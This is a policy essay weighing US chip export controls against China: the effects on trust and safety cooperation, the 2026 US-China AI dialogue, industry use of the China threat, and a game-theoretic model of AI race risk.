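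Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but they fear that it could feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of them also doubted that an AGI race was under way. Even if they are right, American policy and language could make the situation much worse.

### Controls and trust

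Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who questioned the chip shortage in 2025, argued broadly against the controls that year in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He says early research on governing computing power was about misuse by anyone, but narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. In his view, nobody brought in enough people who understood China or the chip industry to think through the consequences.

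Triolo thinks one consequence is that worldwide safety rules are impossible, because they would need the Chinese government and Chinese companies to take part. American blacklists have already made it harder for some leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. Triolo also quotes Dario Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei now argues for staying ahead of China, although Triolo thinks the dangers Amodei described are much closer.

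Triolo worries most that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where American companies' AI chips are made, if it came to believe those companies were close to AGI. The controls could add to this danger, as some effective altruists warned in 2022, because China has less to lose from stopping TSMC's factories if it is already cut off from their best chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads China to look for new leverage, possibly over Taiwan. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and China would lose far more than chips in a war, so the controls are probably a small part of any decision to act against Taiwan.

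Triolo counts China's restrictions on rare earths as retaliation for the chip controls. The restrictions have been costly, but the two countries were also fighting over tariffs at the time, so it is hard to say how much of China's response was about chips.

The claim about trust is plausible. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the breadth of the 2022 rule, and from Jake Sullivan's speech about it, that the US aimed to hold back the whole country. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails (Transformer). This is only one person's remark, and it concerned the plan's language, not chip controls.

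Safety cooperation continued, though. China introduced a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls. That spring, around the time of the H20 ban, Chinese researchers joined Americans and others in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Triolo himself reports both events, but adds that no leading Chinese developer came to Singapore and that Beijing's position remained unclear. The meeting therefore shows that scientists could still work together, but not that governments would.

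He also notes that the United States and China have negotiated over nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, which weakens his argument because they did not trust each other then either. Agreements between rivals usually depend on each side being able to check what the other does. Hostility makes such agreements harder to reach, but the claim that controls rule them out is too strong.

### The dialogue of September 2026

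A partial test came in September 2026. That spring, the United States and China had reportedly been considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The plainer name fits the view that China sees AI as an ordinary general technology, although China also said it valued the US choice of words.

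Critics of the controls can point out that the talks began during a relatively friendly period in chip policy. Washington had opened the way for H200 sales in January, and its rule on renting chips abroad had stalled.

Supporters can point out that the most important controls were still in force when Beijing agreed to talk. China could not buy Blackwell chips or the best chipmaking machines. Beijing had also kept most of the H200s out of the country, so it can't have seen permission to buy them as a large concession. Both governments had other reasons to meet, including trade and the alarming behaviour of AI agents that summer.

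This is weak evidence because it is a single case, and the effect of looser chip policy cannot be separated from everything else that happened at the summit. A dialogue also does not commit either side to build anything more slowly. The months after November should be more informative, because Washington then released its rule on overseas data centres and Congress moved three chip bills into the defence package. If the talks continue despite those measures, that would be better evidence against the critics than the fact that talks began before them. If Beijing withdraws and cites chips as the reason, the critics' case will be much stronger.

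Bessent's record shows that the two policies can easily coexist. In the spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He was also expected to lead the talks, and in November he helped revive the data centre rule.

### A story that companies could use

One claim is that safety groups' language helped popularise an argument their opponents were already using against them. There is plenty of evidence that companies use the threat of China to resist regulation. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain AI superiority (Transformer).

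Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand", as two law scholars write in Lawfare. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, finds the same argument being used in disputes over competition law and data privacy.

Opponents have also used the rivalry with China to attack calls for cooperation. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

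Technology executives were warning about competition from China before safety groups began campaigning for AI chip controls. Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Companies would probably have kept making this argument even if every safety group had stayed silent.

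Safety groups may still have made the argument more believable. Senators expect technology companies to oppose regulation and can discount what they say about China. ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sell no AI products, so when they also described China mainly as an adversary that America had to beat, senators had less reason to doubt the companies. Carson's remark about wanting "our labs to develop the best AI" would fit the industry's own messaging.

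Some effective altruists objected to this kind of language early on. In August 2023 a safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety about a newsletter that said "China" was smuggling chips, buying weaker legal ones and investing in its own industry. The researcher thought this lumped together smugglers, private companies and the government as if they were carrying out one plan, and added that Google and Microsoft compete with each other for chips more directly than either competes with Alibaba.

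Someone replied that governments do affect who gets chips, through subsidies and export controls, and that a company's success usually benefits its home country. The disagreement depended on how quickly Beijing could take over Chinese companies' staff and computers. That is a factual question, and anyone who writes just "China" in a newsletter has assumed the answer. Another critic asked why people who had begun to take power politics seriously assumed that America had to win an arms race, when they could also try to make the race less dangerous.

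*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the cold war framing comes largely from officials and policy experts who treat AI mainly as a matter of national security. The chip campaigns had legal and political reasons to treat it that way too. But a campaigner can argue for keeping a certain chip from the Chinese military without also saying that America must win a race to AGI.

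Scott Alexander accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument but defends the campaigners in Astral Codex Ten. He mainly argues that many people who attack safety rules in the name of beating China also want to sell it chips. He adds that someone who wants to sell chips so that China won't panic about a large American lead cannot consistently object that safety rules would shrink that lead.

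This is a good reply to people who oppose both safety rules and chip controls. It is weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh, who does not want American companies to race faster. Alexander also thinks that if America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who care about safety might have more room to act. The same reasoning suggests that constant talk of victory leaves those officials less room.

The safety groups' language probably did modest extra harm, since companies had far more money and had been using the argument for longer, but the amount is uncertain. The groups could have avoided this harm, unlike some of the controls' other downsides.

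### What China has to gain from restraint

Effective altruists recognised in 2022 that if Washington cut off chips, it could no longer threaten to do so, and that it might later need that threat. Triolo also treats access to chips as leverage, but he suggests that the United States could relax some existing controls, for example on chips for inference, as a step towards an agreement. Washington can make that offer only because the controls exist, so they have some bargaining value under his proposal, provided Washington is willing to give some of them up.

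People who favour the controls often argue that a chip shortage makes an agreement more attractive to China, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from calling it off than one that expects to win. PauseAI says China should want a treaty as long as it reliably stops everyone else too. Amodei proposed a harsher version, an "entente" of democracies meant to leave their adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Triolo thinks anyone who expects China to accept such terms is in for "a rude awakening", and that the attempt could lead to a conflict.

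The argument about bargaining has another weakness, because both governments must agree to a treaty. The chip shortage that makes a halt more attractive to China also makes it less attractive to the United States, since the country that is ahead has more to give up. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that American agreement may be harder to get. Controls help bring about a treaty only if the American government is willing to trade away its lead.

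Alexander adds in a footnote that the two countries are at different stages, with the United States mostly building AI and China mostly learning to make chips. If a treaty stopped both from building more powerful AI, China could keep improving its chips and end the pause in a better position than it started. He thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chipmaking as well, compensate the United States in some other way, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up.

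A pause might therefore suit China now. China would have less reason to accept limits if its factories caught up, which Alexander expects to happen in about 2035. On this view, any bargaining advantage from the controls is temporary.

The controls' effect on verification is also mixed. If China has fewer chips, inspectors have fewer to account for. The smuggling estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret cluster of 10,000 would be 0.5 percent of that. If Chinese companies had also received the 3.4 million H200-class chips they applied for, the same cluster would be less than 0.2 percent of the total, and inspectors would need a much more accurate count to notice it.

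But by Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, enough for 66 secret clusters of that size. Legal sales leave an order, a delivery address and a customer who can be questioned, while smugglers have falsified or destroyed such records. By pushing part of the trade into smuggling, the controls have probably made a future treaty harder to verify, at least until someone can locate the smuggled chips, which location checks on new exports won't do.

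Rendall and colleagues think that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case counting chips would no longer verify anything.

### A simple model of a race

The disagreement is partly about whether a lead reduces risk by more than hostility raises it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who worked on the long-term risks of AI, built a small mathematical model that helps with this question in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They wrote it long before the chip controls.

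In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

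Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e

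The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the second team to take more risk to overtake it. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The model offers some support to both sides of the argument, because a larger lead lowers the risk and greater enmity raises it. If enmity is 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero. If the lead stays at 0.25, doubling enmity raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. Doubling both leaves the risk at 50 percent. In the model, a campaign for chip controls therefore lowers the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

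Nobody can measure enmity, but the size of the lead gives a rough idea of what critics would have to show. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold American advantage in computing power delayed China by about 10 months, and a twofold advantage by about three. If the lead in the model grew in the same proportion, enmity would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit. Enmity can't triple if it started above a third, because its scale stops at 1. This favours the controls, as long as the leading American team is really competing with a Chinese one.

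The leading developer's choice about safety, however, depends on its lead over the second-best developer, which may not be Chinese. If the top two are both American, holding back a Chinese developer in third place doesn't change the leader's choice.

Varying the number of teams leads to a similar conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. With enmity at 1 and capability drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is n / (n + 1) for n teams. With five American developers and one Chinese, the upper end of the count Amodei gave in 2025, the risk is 86 percent. Removing the Chinese developer lowers it to 83 percent. Keeping the Chinese developer but having the five American companies act as one team lowers it to 67 percent. These percentages are far too crude to be forecasts, but the comparison suggests that an agreement among American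 companies could reduce the risk more than excluding a Chinese one.

In the model, more information can unexpectedly raise the risk. Two such teams face a 50 percent risk if neither knows how capable either team is, and 67 percent if both know how capable both teams are. This is awkward for advocates of chip registries and location checks, which would help each side estimate the other's strength.

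Later work makes the result less worrying. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that a race is less risky when each side knows both sides' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Countries compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Better information about chips would therefore be safest when the gap is wide.

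### What the leader does with its lead

The leader in Armstrong's model becomes more careful as soon as it can do so and still win, because it gains nothing from finishing early. Real companies, however, earn money from better AI systems every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), prompted by Amodei's call to pace the frontier, models this more closely. In it, two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

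Both firms may still choose to race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. The model is about firms, not countries, but American firms would have to slow down if the United States used its lead to work on safety.

Like Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that America could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that Washington would then care about safety. They see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration, which talks about global dominance and has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also note that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States as well as restrain one abroad.

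In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players usually portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. This is weak evidence, since it reflects only what players imagine, but it suggests that people who have thought about a race don't take for granted that an American winner would be more careful than a Chinese one.

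Defenders of the controls reasonably answer that American companies were already competing with each other, so they would probably have gone just as fast without the controls, with a stronger Chinese rival as a justification. They add that the controls preserve the option of slowing down later, which might disappear if China caught up.

But the option to slow down has value only if someone might use it, and Amodei's speed limits are still a proposal. In its letters on the H20, ARI asked nothing of American developers in return. The main requirements of the three chip bills apply to chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign toolmakers, and none of the bills requires an American AI developer to slow down.
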